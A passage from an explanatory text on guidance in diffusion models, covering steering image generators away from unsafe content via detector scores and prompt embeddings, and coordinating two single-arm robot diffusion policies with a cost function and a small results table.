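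The shortcut has another source of error, because a detector's score may rank images correctly without being proportional to the probability that they are safe. Suppose a detector outputs the square of the correct probability, so that two images score 0.81 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. The ranking is the same, but the log of the score has twice the slope, so guidance is twice as strong as intended. Other distortions change the strength by different amounts for different images, which can pull harmless images away from what the user asked for.

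Na and colleagues found that this problem was smaller when they steered the prompt instead of the image. The generator receives the prompt as a list of numbers, called an embedding. At each step, their method moves the embedding slightly along the gradient of the detector's score, then computes the generator's score with the new embedding. Every step therefore updates the image with a score that the generator itself produces for some embedding. A large move could still produce an embedding unlike that of any real prompt.

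They report that the method removed nudity, violence and imitations of artists' styles better than the alternatives they tested, while keeping the main content of the prompt. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) reports a further improvement from choosing each correction based on the sample's current state, instead of deriving it directly from one fixed description of unsafe content. Both results come from the methods' own developers and are average rates on benchmarks. Guidance makes unsafe images rarer but does not rule them out, and it can't correct content that the detector misses. An operator who needs a firm limit would still have to check the finished images.

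### Coordinating two robot arms

Diffusion models can also generate actions. A diffusion policy takes a robot's current situation and produces a short sequence of movements by removing noise. In *Coordinated Diffusion*, Peters, Ferranti and colleagues (2026) trained such policies for single robot arms and used guidance to make two arms work together.

Their two arms stand at a table too wide for either to reach across. To move a cube from one end to the other, one arm has to put it down where the other can pick it up. Recording demonstrations with both arms is expensive, so the training data show only one arm at a time. A person writes a cost function J for the joint action, which measures the cube's distance from the goal and penalises collisions and the distance between the cube and the nearer arm.

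As with rewards, the cost defines a target density:

policy of arm 1 × policy of arm 2 × exp(-J/λ) / Z

where a smaller λ makes the cost matter more. Suppose each arm reaches for the cube half the time and stays back half the time. Without guidance, both reach or both stay back in half of all cases. If those cases cost 1 and the others cost 0, their share falls to 0.7 per cent at λ = 0.2. Guiding each arm separately could not achieve this, because each arm should still reach half the time. Only the combination has to change.

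The guidance gradient does not require the slope of J. At each noise level, the sampler draws many candidate joint actions from a Gaussian around the denoised average, simulates what each would do to the cube, and weights it by exp(-J/λ). The guidance term is then

(weighted mean of the candidates - their plain mean) / variance of the noise

This allows cost functions with sudden jumps, such as a fixed penalty for a collision. It also makes the method depend on the simulator's accuracy, since a wrong prediction of the cube's movement gives a wrong weight.

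Peters and colleagues compared the method with classifier guidance of a policy trained on demonstrations with both arms. Each method had 50 simulated attempts.

| Method | Demonstrations | Success, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated diffusion, one-arm data | 200 | 88 |
| Classifier guidance, two-arm data | 200 | 54 |
| Classifier guidance, two-arm data | 1,000 | 92 |

With 50 attempts, the difference between 88 and 92 per cent is only two attempts, but the gap between 88 and 54 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance. The method also ran on two real robot arms, but the evidence for this is a 12-minute video with no measured success rate.

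When Peters and colleagues replaced the weighted candidates with the gradient of a trained cost model, success fell substantially. They suggest that guidance has to make a large correction because two independent policies are so far from coordinated behaviour, and that this makes errors in the gradient more harmful. Performance also dropped when the cost included only the cube's distance from the goal. This simpler cost did not cause the same problem for a policy trained on two-arm demonstrations, because that policy had already learned that one arm should act while the other waits.

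Guidance also can't produce an action that the single-arm policies never take. The training demonstrations each showed one arm working alone, so the people who designed them had to anticipate what teamwork would require. In half of them, the arm returned to its resting position, which would leave room for another arm.
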